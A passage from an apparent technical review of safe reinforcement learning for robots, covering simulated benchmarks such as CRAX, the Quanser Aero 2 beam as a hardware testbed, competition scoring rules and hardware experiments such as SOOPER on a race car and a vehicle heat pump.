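*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) extends Safety Gym to eight ready-made robots, including a drone and an arm, with seven kinds of task and eight kinds of constraint. The suite includes seven safe learning algorithms and an unconstrained one, all with the same underlying learner, network size and training procedure, so it is easier to attribute a difference in results to the safety method. Human-robot gym, a suite for robot arms that work near people, includes a safety shield, a type of safety filter.

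### CRAX

In June 2026, Tomilin and colleagues released *CRAX*, which runs both the simulation and the learning on a graphics processor. It has eight robots and eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. In three of the tasks, a robot moves around an arena with obstacles or a boundary, and in a fourth it must walk or run without breaking a speed limit. The other four are new:

- A humanoid has to move forward under a low ceiling.
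- A two-legged walker has to step around hazards on a path.
- A six-legged robot has to walk while keeping two, three or four of its feet off the floor.
- A two-link arm has to reach a target without crossing hazards.

On three comparable tasks, *CRAX* reached peak speeds of 340,000 to about a million steps per second, while Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, reached 3,000 to 20,000 on the same hardware. The full comparison covers eight methods on eight tasks, with three levels and ten seeds, for a total of 1,920 runs of 500 million steps each. These runs took two weeks on one graphics processor, and Tomilin and colleagues estimate that they would take close to a year with Safety-Gymnasium.

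The table summarises the 24 combinations of task and level. A method is safe on a combination if its final average episode cost is below 25, and it wins if it has the highest return among the safe methods.

| Method | How it treats cost | Wins | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 2 | 12% |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward | 1 | 50% |
| PPOLag | Adjusts a penalty according to the excess cost | 2 | 96% |
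| PPOPID | Does the same with a more responsive adjustment | 1 | 79% |
| PPOSauté | Shows the agent its remaining budget | 1 | 25% |
| P3O | Raises the penalty while cost is over budget | 8 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | Limits each update and bounds the expected cost | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | Alternates between raising reward and lowering cost | 3 | 58% |

Tomilin and colleagues conclude that no method is best on every task, but they rate P3O and FOCOPS as the strongest overall. PPOLag was the safest but often had low returns. At the hardest level of the goal-reaching task, PPOLag's return was 7, while P3O stayed within the budget with a return of 56.

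The detailed scores show that both summary columns can be misleading. PPOPID was safe on only half of the middle-level tasks, but its average cost there never exceeded 26.5, against a budget of 25, while unconstrained PPO reached 1,245 on one of them. The "safe" column counts both results as failures. At the easiest goal-reaching level, FOCOPS had the highest return but lost to PPOLag because its cost was 25.1 instead of 24.9. Methods that settle near the budget can finish on either side of it by chance.

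A win can also be weak evidence that a method learned to act safely. P3O won the hardest level of walking with raised feet with a return of 0.1, because every other method either exceeded the cost budget or scored 0.0. Unconstrained PPO earned 15.6 on that task, so none of the methods learned to do it safely. PPO's two wins came on tasks where it stayed within the budget despite ignoring cost, so those tasks barely tested the constraint.

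A single setting can determine whether a method is safe. On the easiest levels of the goal-reaching and block-pushing tasks, raising PPOSauté's discount on the remaining budget from 0.95 to 0.999 reduced its cost from above 80 to 4 or less, but also reduced its return to below zero. The costs of PPOLag, PPOPID and FOCOPS mostly stayed near the budget across settings, although their returns varied widely.

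Most of these results come from agents that receive exact measurements of the robot's joints and surroundings. When Tomilin and colleagues gave agents small camera images instead, no method learned a useful policy on five of the eight tasks, even at the easiest level and without a constraint. On the other three, returns fell and the budget became harder to meet, especially with a camera that viewed the robot from outside.

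*CRAX* doesn't yet support some types of collision, and its evaluation covers only budgets on expected cost. It also leaves out methods that learn a model of the machine, such as SOOPER and SBSRL. This is a significant gap for work on hardware, because these methods aim to learn from far less data. At ten steps per second, the *CRAX* training allowance of 500 million steps would take about 19 months of continuous running on the real beam.

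### What a simulator leaves out

Ray and colleagues say their environments are inspired by practical safety problems in robotics but are not exact simulations of them. The most obvious omission is damage. A simulated robot that drives through a hazard still works perfectly at the next step, so it can make the same mistake thousands of times, whereas the first serious violation on a physical machine may end the experiment. Many algorithms depend on being able to repeat mistakes. Ray and colleagues note that standard learners that build no model and store no past experience have to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them.

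Simulated parts don't wear out unless someone programs them to. In *safe-control-gym*, for example, an experimenter can vary a robot's mass or the length of the pole in the cart-pole task, but has to choose how much they vary. A real bearing stiffens at a rate that nobody knows in advance.

Simulated suites can also leave out delay. A simulator can pause while the agent computes its next action, so a slow policy has no disadvantage. On the beam, even one time step of delay means that failure becomes unavoidable sooner. A suite can include delays, but only those that someone has measured or guessed.

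Resetting a simulated robot takes no human effort. In the *CRAX* task of stepping around hazards, an episode lasts at most 2,000 steps, so a full training run needs at least 250,000 resets. If a person took 30 seconds to put a real walker back at the start, the resets alone would take 87 days.

The hardest omission to fix is limits that people discover only by exceeding them. Suppose a motor overheats after ten minutes at full power, and nobody knows this. The simulation doesn't model the motor's temperature, so an agent that runs the motor at full power for an hour records no safety violations. Researchers can test an agent on a limit they haven't told it about, but only if they know about the limit themselves.

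Two simulators of the same task can produce different training behaviour even when the final results are similar. Tomilin and colleagues trained a four-legged robot under the same speed limit in *CRAX* and in Safety-Gymnasium, using PPO-Lagrangian in both. Both runs ended with a return near 3,000 and a cost close to the budget. But the return levelled off after about 1 million steps in *CRAX* and 1.9 million in Safety-Gymnasium, and the cost overshot the budget less in *CRAX*. The simulators compute contacts differently and the two versions of the algorithm also differ, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The discrepancy is worrying for safe exploration, which depends on what happens during training.

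### Whether benchmarks widen the gap

Brescia, Maci and colleagues (2023) argue in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Navigation of a Driveable Vertical Mast Lift* that benchmark environments can widen the gap between research and industrial use. They warn that methods developed in simple scenarios may not generalise to machines like the mast lift, a vehicle weighing several hundred kilograms that raises a worker in a basket. Driving it safely means avoiding both obstacles and mast vibration.

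One study simulated a lift and trained eight algorithms to drive it to a goal among three obstacles, then tested them among 20. No algorithm met the constraints throughout training, and none met them in every test. CVPO had hundreds of violations in testing, at about 3 metres per second. CPO did best, with few violations, all at low speed. It had exceeded the budget on nearly all of the Safety Gym environments, so an algorithm's ranking can evidently change from one set of tasks to another.

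The experiment is weaker evidence for the complaint than it appears, because it was also a simulation, built with Safety Gym, and its obstacles were the same kind of circles on the floor. CVPO also trained for only 333,000 steps, because its implementation worked better with fewer steps, while most of the other algorithms trained for 10 million.

The penalty also seems to contain a mistake. As published, it applies only inside the obstacle and is proportional to the robot's distance from the obstacle's centre, so a robot that drives deeper in receives a smaller penalty, which reaches zero at the centre. If the code matches the published formula, some of the violations may be due to this mistake instead of the algorithms.

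The main defense of simulated benchmarks is that some experiments are practical only in simulation. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that experiments on real robots matter, but chose simulation so that more researchers could take part. Their simulator collects data 10 to 20 times faster than real time. A simulator also avoids the counting errors that sensor noise causes, and it makes running many seeds practical.

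Brescia and colleagues relied on the same advantages of simulation. They tested their best policy with the mast extended by 3 metres and an extra 100 kilograms in the basket, and found that the vibration remained negligible. Running this test first on a real lift could have tipped it over. Their complaint is more convincing as an objection to what the standard suites measure. Few suites record how fast a robot is moving when it violates a limit, although a simulator could easily report it. But a simulated lift can't show whether the real mast would vibrate in the same way, so Brescia and colleagues call for tests in real scenarios.

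## Physical testbeds and the rules of a hardware test

On hardware, the choice of device determines which mistakes are possible and how many the experimenter can afford.

| Class of testbed | Degrees of freedom | Control rate | Typical limits | Cost of a failure | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotor beam (Aero 2) | 1 or 2 | 10 to 500 Hz | Pitch, voltage, current | A knock against the stop, or at worst an overheated motor | Beam returns to level |
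| Pendulums and cart-poles | 2 | Up to 500 Hz | Speed, torque, length of track | Strained motor or bent link | Pendulum comes to hang down, cart drives back |
| Small cars and drones | 3 (car) or 6 (drone) | 25 to 30 Hz | Obstacles, edge of the arena, tilt | Broken propellers or a lost drone | Vehicle returns by itself, or a person fetches it |
| Robot arms and hands | 6 or 7 per arm, more with a hand | 30 to 50 Hz | Joint angle and speed, force, workspace | Broken gripper or workpiece, or an injury | Programmed motion or a person |
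| Industrial test benches | Often one rotating shaft | Depends on the part | Speed, torque, temperature, pressure | The part, and sometimes the bench | Run down, cool, replace broken parts |

### What each class can test

Bench devices are good for testing whether a learner allows for momentum, because they can repeat the same short motion hundreds of times. In a cart-pole, a single motor drives a cart along a track while a pole swings freely on top, and the cart can hit the end of the track. A rotary pendulum avoids that problem because its motor turns a horizontal arm with the pendulum at its tip.

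The double pendulum is harder to control. Its motion is chaotic, so a small error in the model soon leads to a completely different swing. *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Athletic Intelligence* (Wiebe, Turcato et al., 2025) describes one with links of 0.2 and 0.3 metres, which is part of RealAIGym, a collection of open-source robots with few joints. The same hardware can run with the main motor at the shoulder or at the elbow. *AI Olympics challenge with Evolutionary Soft Actor Critic* (2024), an account by one competing team, reports that the simulated version runs at 500 Hz.

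A drone cannot stop safely in mid-air because it falls if its motors cut out. This makes it a stricter test of planning ahead than the beam. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, a small quadrotor flew a figure of eight with an amplitude of 2 metres, twice in 15 seconds, while cameras tracked its position. Mistakes are less serious with small cars, which also suit automatic scoring. *The AI Driving Olympics at NeurIPS 2018* (2019) planned model towns that would locate each vehicle and score its driving without a person watching.

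Tests on robot arms can also involve contact with objects, where force matters as much as position. An industrial test bench holds one part, such as a pump or gearbox, and loads it as a real machine would. It can test temperature and pressure limits that barely apply to the smaller devices. But each episode may include a long cooling period, and a serious violation can destroy the part.

### The Quanser Aero 2

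The beam in the running example is a 4.7-kilogram device, 52 centimetres wide and 40 high. According to *Aero 2*, Quanser's product page, users can lock either axis, change the propellers and turn the thrusters. With both axes free, the device can pitch and yaw like a helicopter, with no limit on yaw. Sliding tungsten masses let an experimenter unbalance the beam. In *Exploring the Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Aerospace Control*, Schäfer (2024) gives the reasons for choosing the device as a testbed: it is nonlinear, it has several inputs and outputs, and its equations of motion can be worked out.

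Quanser lists the pitch sensor's resolution as 2,880 counts per revolution, or one every 0.125 degrees. Schäfer, Rehrl and colleagues (2024) put it at about 0.18 degrees in *Comparison of Model Predictive Control and Proximal Policy Optimization*. A speed computed from two readings 0.1 seconds apart therefore comes in steps of 1.3 to 1.8 degrees per second. The device also has a gyroscope, which can measure rotation speed directly.

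Experiments with learning agents commonly allow the full range of −24 to +24 volts, but Quanser's *Aero 2 User Manual* (2022) lists that as the maximum and recommends staying between −18 and +18 volts. An agent can therefore exceed the recommended range at every step without violating the pitch limit. The manual also lists a continuous current of 0.5 amps and a peak of 2 amps.

The published models of the beam also disagree, and the difference affects safety. The point of no return calculated earlier, 45 degrees per second at a pitch of 25 degrees, relies on the parameters that da Silva Lima and Bessa used in simulation. Schäfer and colleagues fitted a model to measurements of their own device:

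$$\ddot\theta \approx -0.82\,\sin\theta - 0.05\,\dot\theta + 0.068\,V$$

where θ is in radians and V in volts. (They give the linear form, with θ in place of sin θ.) In this model, gravity is only about a fifth as strong relative to the beam's inertia, so it helps much less with braking. The highest recoverable speed at 25 degrees falls to about 34 degrees per second, or 30 if the motors stay within the recommended 18 volts.

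The fitted model matches a real beam better. In da Silva Lima and Bessa's model, holding the beam at 40 degrees would take 34 volts, more than the amplifier can supply, yet Schäfer and colleagues had their real beam follow targets of 40 degrees. Researchers often vary a simulator's parameters during training to guard against such errors, but Langschwert and colleagues vary theirs by only 30% either way, much less than this disagreement.

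The device has some built-in protection. Quanser's driver documentation describes signals for amplifier faults and stalled motors, and a watchdog timer that sets the outputs to preset values if the control program stops responding. Setting the outputs to zero volts doesn't stop a moving beam. In the fitted model, a beam that passes 25 degrees at more than about 15 degrees per second coasts past 30 degrees with the motors off. At 40 degrees per second, it reaches the end of its 45-degree range.

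Resets are slow without motor power, because the beam has very little friction. In the fitted model, a beam released at 30 degrees takes more than two minutes to settle within 1 degree of level. Schäfer and colleagues' test sequence changes the target every 10 seconds over an 80-second episode. The last target is zero, so the controller brings the beam back to level, which avoids most of the wait.

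### What a hardware protocol has to fix

The experimenter should settle the rules before training starts, because each one can change the violation count. The first decision is where the agent learns. Schäfer and colleagues trained an agent for 1 million steps in simulation, which took 102 minutes on average, and then for 500,000 steps on the beam, which took 15 hours and 10 minutes. The steps on the beam took just under 14 of those hours, and the remaining time comes to about 7 seconds per episode.

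A record from the second stage alone would measure the safety of adapting a trained policy, which is easier than learning from scratch. If all the learning happens in simulation, as with the quadrotor in *Safety Filtering While Training*, the hardware test measures only how well the policy transfers.

The next decision is which limits to state and which to enforce. For the beam, a protocol might state a pitch limit of 30 degrees, enforce a limit of 40 with an automatic stop, and note the maker's limit of 45. It should do the same for voltage and current. Langschwert and colleagues restricted the conventional test signals in their comparison to ±7.2 volts to protect the hardware. In the fitted model, a steady 7.2 volts holds the beam at about 37 degrees, but suddenly applying that voltage from rest would swing it much further.

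A hardware test also needs a record of violations, preferably from a sensor that the learner does not use. If one camera system both steers a drone and detects its violations, an error in that system can cause a collision and leave it unrecorded. Recording should continue during resets, because a violation caused by a reset program is just as damaging, though it should be reported separately from the learner's own.

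Human help is easy to undercount. AutoSERL, the method in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), replaces a human operator with automatic corrections. A person demonstrates the task once. During training, if the robot's hand strays more than 2 centimetres from the demonstrated path, the program can guide it back to within half a centimetre. If the hand gets stuck near the object, the program moves it back to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. In most runs, corrections stop permanently after a successful episode with fewer than ten of them, and they are always off during evaluation.

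AutoSERL's automatic corrections are interventions even though no person makes them, and the paper plots how they decline over training. People still labelled successes by hand, but a protocol that recorded only how often an operator steered the robot would show no human help. Logging operator corrections, automatic corrections, manual resets and minutes of human work separately is more informative.

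Wear and temperature can change how the hardware responds, so measurements need to be repeated. The simplest check is to run a fixed sequence of voltages before, during and after training and compare the motions. Schäfer and colleagues used such a sequence, with steps from 0 to 7.5 volts, to fit their model, and it could also be used to check for drift. Quanser's driver reports motor current but lists no temperature channel, so an experimenter who wants to track heating has to add a sensor or estimate it from the current.

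The order of runs can also bias a comparison. If one algorithm always runs on a cold motor in the morning and another on a warm motor in the afternoon, a difference in their results may come from the motor's temperature. Alternating the algorithms, with the same warm-up before each run, reduces this risk.

### How an automatic stop hides violations

Suppose the stated limit on the beam is 30 degrees, and an automatic stop at 25 degrees applies full reverse voltage and ends the episode. The learner triggers the stop in 40 of 100 episodes. In 38 of them the beam is moving slowly enough to stop before 30 degrees, and in the other two it goes past. The log then contains violations in 2% of episodes, although without the stop the beam could have passed the limit in up to 40%.

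The true figure for the learner alone is between 2 and 40 episodes, because it might have braked in time in some of the stopped episodes. The hardware log can't narrow this range, since it doesn't show what would have happened without the stop. The experimenter can at least publish both numbers. Replaying each stopped episode from the moment of the stop in an accurate simulator would give an estimate between them.

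This happened on a small scale when Schäfer and colleagues measured their beam. To keep the beam from hitting its mechanical limit, their program applied 5 volts in the opposite direction whenever the beam was close to the limit and still moving towards it. The recorded voltage has spikes at about 350 and 870 seconds, when the program did this. A count of collisions would include neither event. No agent was learning at the time, but the mechanism would affect a training run in the same way.

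*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, June 2026) uses hard limits on a much larger scale. It lets coding agents (language models that write and run programs) improve robot policies with little supervision. The setup has eight identical stations, each with two six-joint arms and a gripper on each arm. The policy sends commands at 30 Hz, and the joint controllers run at 100 Hz. The tasks include inserting pins into 4-millimetre holes and seating a graphics card in its socket.

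Before the policies train, the coding agents write programs for the safety limits, the success check and the reset, and refine them with human feedback. These programs then stay fixed. If a robot leaves its permitted region, the episode counts as a failure and the robot resets automatically. To reset the graphics-card task, the robot locates the card with its cameras, pulls it out of the socket and carries it to a parking position. The grippers also have a force limit, so a misaligned push stalls instead of causing damage.

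Ending an episode as soon as the robot crosses a limit is a sensible way to run robots unattended, but it may make exploration look safer than it is. No excursion can last long, so measures of duration are almost useless. A crossing also counts as the same kind of failure as a missed hole. Xiao and colleagues measure success, time, and the use of robots, processors and language-model tokens, but none of these metrics separates limit crossings from other failures.

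The headline success rate of 99% does not fill this gap either, because it allows up to eight retries within an episode. If eight tries were independent, a policy with a 44% chance of success on each would reach 99%. Xiao and colleagues point out that the tries are not independent, since the policy can react to its last mistake, and they want to reward recovery. Allowing retries is reasonable when measuring skill, but the failed tries may involve hard contacts, which a safety record should include.

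The reset position also affects the violation count. In the contact-heavy tasks, ENPIRE resets the robot to the start of the hardest phase, such as just above the hole. This saves time, but the resulting violation rate applies only to that phase and can't be compared with a rate for the whole task.

Ending an episode at a limit can encourage unsafe behaviour. In Schäfer and colleagues' experiment, the reward at each step is minus the distance from the target angle, so each further step can only lower the return. If a stop ended the episode early, a learner far from its target could get a higher return by triggering it. A large enough penalty for the stop removes this incentive. ENPIRE's reward, which is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, doesn't create the incentive.

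### Competitions on shared hardware

Competitions come closest to a common hardware test, because the organisers own the device and write one set of rules for everyone. Three of them treated safety in very different ways.

| | Drone competition, 2022 | Air hockey, 2023 | AI Olympics, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device | Small quadrotor | Seven-joint arm | Double pendulum |
| Safety in the score | No collision or violation in the last episode | Penalty points in every episode | Small deduction for speed, no violation count |
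| Did hardware results count? | Yes, as one of five levels | No | Yes |

*A Remote Sim2real Aerial Competition* (Teetaert, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes the drone competition at IROS, a robotics conference. Entrants had to fly a quadrotor through a series of gates without knowing exactly its mass, the wind or the gates' positions. Controllers could learn between steps and between episodes. To succeed at a level, a controller had to avoid collisions and violations in the last episode, but not in earlier ones.

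A controller that crashed in every earlier episode could therefore get the same safety result as one that never crashed. The earlier episodes affected a separate efficiency score, but only through flight time and computing time. The competition set out to evaluate safety and learning, so it is surprising that it did not score safety during learning.

The Robot Air Hockey Challenge has the most detailed safety score of the three. *A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge* (Liu, Günster and colleagues, 2024) describes a game between two industrial arms that receive 50 commands per second. In each episode of up to 500 steps, an entry received 3 penalty points if the mallet left its permitted area, 2 if a joint exceeded its position limit and 1 if a joint exceeded its speed limit. Slow computation added between 0.5 and 2 points. The joint limits applied to the commands, so an unsafe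 command counted even if the arm didn't follow it.

The organisers classed entries with at most 500 penalty points in 1,000 episodes as "deployable" and ranked them above all others, regardless of playing strength. One team with 920 penalty points fell into a lower class despite having the third-highest playing score. Another team had no penalty points but never scored a goal in the hitting task.

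The threshold is generous, since a policy could move the mallet out of its area in 166 of 1,000 episodes and still qualify. In a full 15-minute game, the equivalent limit of 45 points allows this about once a minute. The points also don't depend on duration, so one step outside the area carries the same penalty as 500 steps.

All of this scoring took place in simulation. Liu and colleagues then ran the top three entries on the real arms, where all three performed considerably worse. Delays of about 40 milliseconds, or two control steps, could make motions that were reasonable in the simulator unsafe on the arms. The organisers had to add a safety layer and tune the entries by hand, even though all three had qualified as deployable. They still conclude that their simulated evaluation closely predicts real results, but three entries and two recorded games are weak evidence for that, especially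 after so much tuning.

The AI Olympics with RealAIGym put more weight on hardware. In the second edition, at IROS 2024, teams first competed in simulation. The best four then operated the real pendulum remotely, collected data from it and adjusted their controllers on site. In the final, each controller had ten trials of 10 seconds to swing the pendulum up and keep it there while the motors applied random disturbances. Wiebe and colleagues scored each trial as

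$$S_p = c_{succ}\left[1 - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i}\tanh(w_i c_i)\right]$$

where $c_{succ}$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The five costs $c_i$ are time, energy, torque, roughness of the torque and speed, with weights $w_i$. Each can lower the score by at most 0.2, however large it gets. A controller that swings dangerously fast but succeeds can therefore still score close to 0.8 if its other costs are low. The score also leaves out whatever happened while teams collected data and tuned their controllers on the device.

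The same behaviour would get different results under these rules. Suppose a controller exceeds a joint's speed limit in nine of ten episodes but not in the last. Under the drone competition's rule, it gets a perfect safety result. Under the air hockey rule, it gets 9 points over the ten episodes, which puts it in the middle class, "improvable". In the AI Olympics, which doesn't count violations, it loses at most 0.2 per trial for speed.

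### Why there is no standard hardware benchmark

Wiebe and colleagues write that many frameworks compare controllers in simulation, but only a few offer a standardised real robot that is open and easy to reproduce. Cost and access are part of the reason, and were also part of the reason Yuan and colleagues chose simulation. Liu and colleagues had too little time on their robot arms to let entrants train or collect data on them, and engineers had to supervise the equipment. The shortage affects safe exploration most, because the hardware is needed throughout training, while testing a finished policy can take a few minutes.

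Robots also differ in hardware, software and control systems, so results from one may not carry over to another. Open designs and commercial devices such as the Aero 2 make laboratories' devices more alike, but not identical. In Schäfer and colleagues' fitted model of the Aero 2, the pull of gravity on the beam, relative to the beam's inertia, is about a quarter weaker than in the values from Quanser's manual. Xiao and colleagues report that friction and the motion of objects vary between trials and between robots, even though their eight stations have identical hardware.

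Agreeing on how to record safety would be much easier than agreeing on a device. The drone competition could have published the number of collisions in every episode without changing its task, and the AI Olympics could have logged how often each joint exceeded a stated speed.

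## Experiments on real hardware and their results

A hardware experiment tests safe exploration only if the agent is still learning while it controls the device. Agents learned this way in recent experiments on a laboratory testbed, a remote-controlled car and a vehicle's heat pump. Other researchers trained their agents in simulation and ran only the finished policies on robots.

### Safe tuning of a quadrotor

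Early hardware work tuned existing controllers, a simpler problem than learning a whole policy. SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, searches for good controller settings, such as how strongly the controller reacts to an error, and keeps them fixed during each run. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig applied the approach to a quadrotor in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016).

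The experimenter has to give SafeOpt at least one safe setting to start from. SafeOpt then predicts the outcome of other settings, with a larger margin of error for settings unlike those already tried. It tries a new setting only if the worst outcome within that margin is acceptable.

Suppose the beam's controller has one adjustable gain, and a gain of 1 makes the beam peak at 22 degrees, against a limit of 30. For a gain of 1.2, the predicted peak is 25 degrees, give or take 3, so SafeOpt can try it. For 1.4, the prediction is 27 degrees, give or take 5, which could exceed the limit, so SafeOpt can't try it yet. If the run at 1.2 then peaks at 24 degrees, the prediction for 1.4 might change to 26 degrees, give or take 3, and SafeOpt could then try that gain.

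Wendl and colleagues point out that this line of work handles only a few parameters and typically ignores how one action affects the next state. Even a small neural network has far more parameters; the policy network that Langschwert and colleagues used for the beam has about 14,600. A 2017 extension handled sequences of actions, but it required someone to reset the system at every time step, which is impossible with a quadrotor in flight.

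### A safe set computed before learning

In July 2026, Schäfer and colleagues reported learning on a nonlinear laboratory testbed with one degree of freedom. The system had to stay within hard limits and never enter a state from which it could not recover. The method uses a mathematical model of the device as prior knowledge, and much of the safety work takes place before training starts.

They first use the model to compute a feasible set, $\mathcal F$, which contains every combination of state and action that still allows the system to stay within its limits. They find these combinations with model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead and checks the plan against the limits. During training, a filter replaces the learner's proposal $a_L$ with the closest action in the set:

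$$a^* = \arg\min_a \lVert a - a_L \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad (s,a) \in \mathcal F$$

For the beam, with the simulation parameters of da Silva Lima and Bessa and steps of 0.1 seconds, part of such a set would look like this:

| Speed at a pitch of 25° | Voltages in the set | If the learner proposes +24 V |
|---|---|---|
| 20° per second | −24 to +24 | The beam receives +24 V |
| 40° per second | −24 to about −9 | The beam receives about −9 V |
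| 50° per second | None | No safe action exists |

The predictive filter of Wabersich and Zeilinger would make the same decisions, but it computes a plan at every step. Schäfer and colleagues argue that online checks are often too slow for fast control loops, while Wabersich and Zeilinger argue that avoiding offline computation makes their method scale better. Which argument matters more depends on the device. If the set is a grid with 100 values each for angle, speed and voltage, the beam has a million combinations, which a computer can check in about 17 minutes at a millisecond each. A seven-joint arm has seven angles, seven speeds and seven torques, so even ten values for each would give $10^{21}$ combinations.

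The set is reliable only if the model is accurate. In the model that Schäfer and colleagues fitted to a real Aero 2 in 2024, gravity and the rotors brake the beam less strongly than they do with the simulation parameters. Suppose the filter uses the table above, but the beam behaves like the fitted model. At 25 degrees and 40 degrees per second, the filter applies 9 volts of reverse thrust for one step. Even with full braking after that, the beam peaks at nearly 34 degrees, so the filter would have allowed an action that leads to a violation.

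In their abstract, Schäfer and colleagues report successful exploration and stable policy convergence on the physical device. The abstract does not give the number of runs or violations, or specify whether "convergence" refers to the return, the policy or the machine's motion. The filter stays on after training, so a record with no violations would not show that the actions the learner proposed were safe.

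### A race car that starts from a cautious policy

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on a remote-controlled race car that receives 60 commands per second. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres while avoiding them. Formally, its expected cost had to stay within a budget. As prior knowledge, SOOPER had a cautious driving policy from a simulator based on the car's physics. It then continued learning from drives with the real car, in five independent runs.

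SOOPER lets the learner act only while the cost so far, plus a pessimistic estimate Q of the further cost under the cautious policy, stays below the budget d:

$$\sum_{\tau=0}^{t-1} \gamma^\tau c_\tau + \gamma^t Q(s_t,a_t) < d$$

The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later costs less weight. SOOPER makes Q pessimistic by adding a penalty wherever its model of the car is uncertain. The model is a group of neural networks, and SOOPER measures uncertainty by how much their predictions disagree.

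For example, suppose the budget is 5 and the car has incurred a cost of 2 so far (ignoring the discount). The learner proposes a shortcut between two tyres. The model predicts a further cost of 1, and the uncertainty penalty adds 3. The total is 6, so the cautious policy takes over. After more driving near tyres, the penalty might fall to 1. The total would then be 4, and the learner could try the shortcut.

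Between real drives, the learner practises in its model. A practice run ends when the rule above would hand control to the cautious policy. The learner then receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the cautious policy would earn from that point. If the cautious policy would earn 40 and a safe shortcut would earn 70, the learner gets more reward by finding the shortcut. Some earlier methods also ended runs at a takeover, but left the designer to choose the final reward. Because safety affects practice only through how a run ends, SOOPER can use standard learning algorithms that aren't designed to handle constraints.

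By the end of training, the car's return was about twice that of the cautious policy, and its measured cost met the constraint throughout. Wendl and colleagues plot the mean and standard error over the five runs, so a single run could have exceeded the cost limit without the plot showing it. Return and cost also don't show how often the cautious policy took over, or how fast the car was moving when it incurred a cost.

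SOOPER's safety proof, which also underlies its regret bound, does not fully cover the car. The proof assumes that the model's uncertainty estimates are accurate, but disagreement between networks only approximates the true uncertainty. It also assumes that the next state depends only on the current state, the action and independent noise. The car's motors and the motion-capture system both respond with a delay, so its next position also depends on earlier commands. The experiment therefore tests whether SOOPER still works when its assumptions hold only roughly.

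In another version of the experiment, the starting policy came from data collected with the real car instead of from a simulator. A similar test in simulation used 2 million recorded steps, which would take more than nine hours of driving to collect on a real car at 60 steps per second.

Wendl and colleagues leave two problems for future work: learning without resets, and limiting the probability of entering particular states. Such a limit would come closer to a rule like "don't hit the tyres".

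### A heat pump on a vehicle test bench

Garg, Silvas and Willems (2025), in *Safe and time-efficient exploration in Reinforcement Learning-based control*, let an agent tune the heat pump that cools an electric vehicle's cabin. The vehicle stood in a climate chamber on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that let it drive in place. The agent controlled only the target for subcooling, which is how far the liquid refrigerant cools below its condensing temperature. The target affects the heat pump's efficiency, but raising it also raises the pressure after the compressor. That pressure had to stay below 21 bar in one test and 19 bar in the other.

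The agent had no model of the heat pump, but it was given a safe starting target and the pressure limit. Existing conventional controllers brought the system to each target and held it there. The method also assumes that pressure changes in only one direction as the target rises. The agent first tries small steps on either side of the starting target to find which direction is dangerous.

Each trial consists of setting a target, waiting for the system to settle and averaging the readings. In the simulated tests, a trial took about five minutes. One trial has no effect on the next, so Garg and colleagues treat the task as a contextual bandit problem, a form of reinforcement learning without sequences of actions. Unlike on the beam, the agent therefore doesn't have to learn when to start braking.

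To choose a target, the agent predicts the reward across the range and looks for targets where the prediction is uncertain and a better result still seems possible. If the most promising target lies beyond the explored range, towards the pressure limit, the agent takes a limited step in that direction. In the simulated tests, the step was 30/B degrees, where B is a barrier value that grows as the pressure approaches the limit. Exploration stopped when B reached 170, which Garg and colleagues equate with a pressure 1 bar below the limit. By then, the step was less than 0.2 degrees.

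Two constants in the published formula for B seem to be swapped. As printed, the formula gives a B of only about 0.8 at 1 bar below the limit, which would allow steps of almost 40 degrees. Switching the constants gives about 190, much closer to the stated value.

Garg and colleagues report one learning run on the real vehicle at each of two pressure limits, with no violations in either. With the 21-bar limit, the agent tried eight targets and settled on 15.3 degrees; with the 19-bar limit, it settled on 14.8 degrees. A separate sweep through the range had found that the best target was 14.4 degrees, and both final rewards were within 2% of the best. Few hardware experiments can compare their result with a measured optimum.

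These runs were fairly easy tests of safety because the agent had little to gain by going near the pressure limit. According to the sweep, the pressure would reach its limit at a target of 21.2 degrees in one test and 25.3 in the other. (The paper lists the higher target under the stricter limit, which is probably another swap, since pressure rises with the target.) Even under the stricter limit, the best target was therefore about 7 degrees away from a violation.

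The simulated test was harder because the best target, 24 degrees, was only 1 degree below the critical one. The agent stopped at 23.7 degrees after 18 trials, without violating the pressure limit. A learner that picked targets at random needed 25 trials, and one that always picked the most uncertain target needed 22. Both violated the limit, but they had no information about it and could choose targets up to 40 degrees. The comparison shows that the barrier is useful, but gives little indication of how this method compares with other safe ones.

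The agent estimates risk from readings averaged after the system has settled, so a brief pressure peak while the target is changing would not affect the estimate. Garg and colleagues plan to study the stability of the whole system and test a wider range of conditions before the agent learns in a vehicle on the road.

### Policies trained in simulation

Mestres and colleagues trained policies for a Unitree G1 humanoid and a Crazyflie, a palm-sized drone, entirely in simulation, then ran them on the robots without further training. For walking, the humanoid had to keep its base at least 0.67 metres high, its sideways tilt within 20 degrees, its forward or backward tilt within about 29 degrees, and its centre of pressure within the area spanned by its feet. Other policies had height limits for squatting and crawling. The drone had to fly to changing targets without hitting obstacles or leaving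 its arena.

The method, RSGF-RL, applies the safety constraint to each change in the policy's parameters:

$$\min_{\xi} \; \tfrac12 \lVert \xi - g \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \alpha V_1 + \nabla V_1^\top \xi + \tfrac{\beta}{2} \lVert \xi \rVert^2 \le 0$$

Here g is the direction that improves the reward fastest, ξ is the direction the algorithm chooses, and $V_1$ is the amount by which the expected cost exceeds its limit. The gradient $\nabla V_1$ describes how the cost changes with the parameters, and α and β are positive constants. The algorithm chooses ξ to be as close as possible to g without making the policy unsafe.

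For a policy with one parameter, where g = 1, α = β = 1 and the cost gradient is 4, the algorithm chooses ξ = 0.47 if the cost is 2 below its limit. This is about half the change it would make based on reward alone. If the cost is at the limit, ξ is 0. If the cost is 2 above the limit, ξ is −0.54, which lowers both the cost and the reward.

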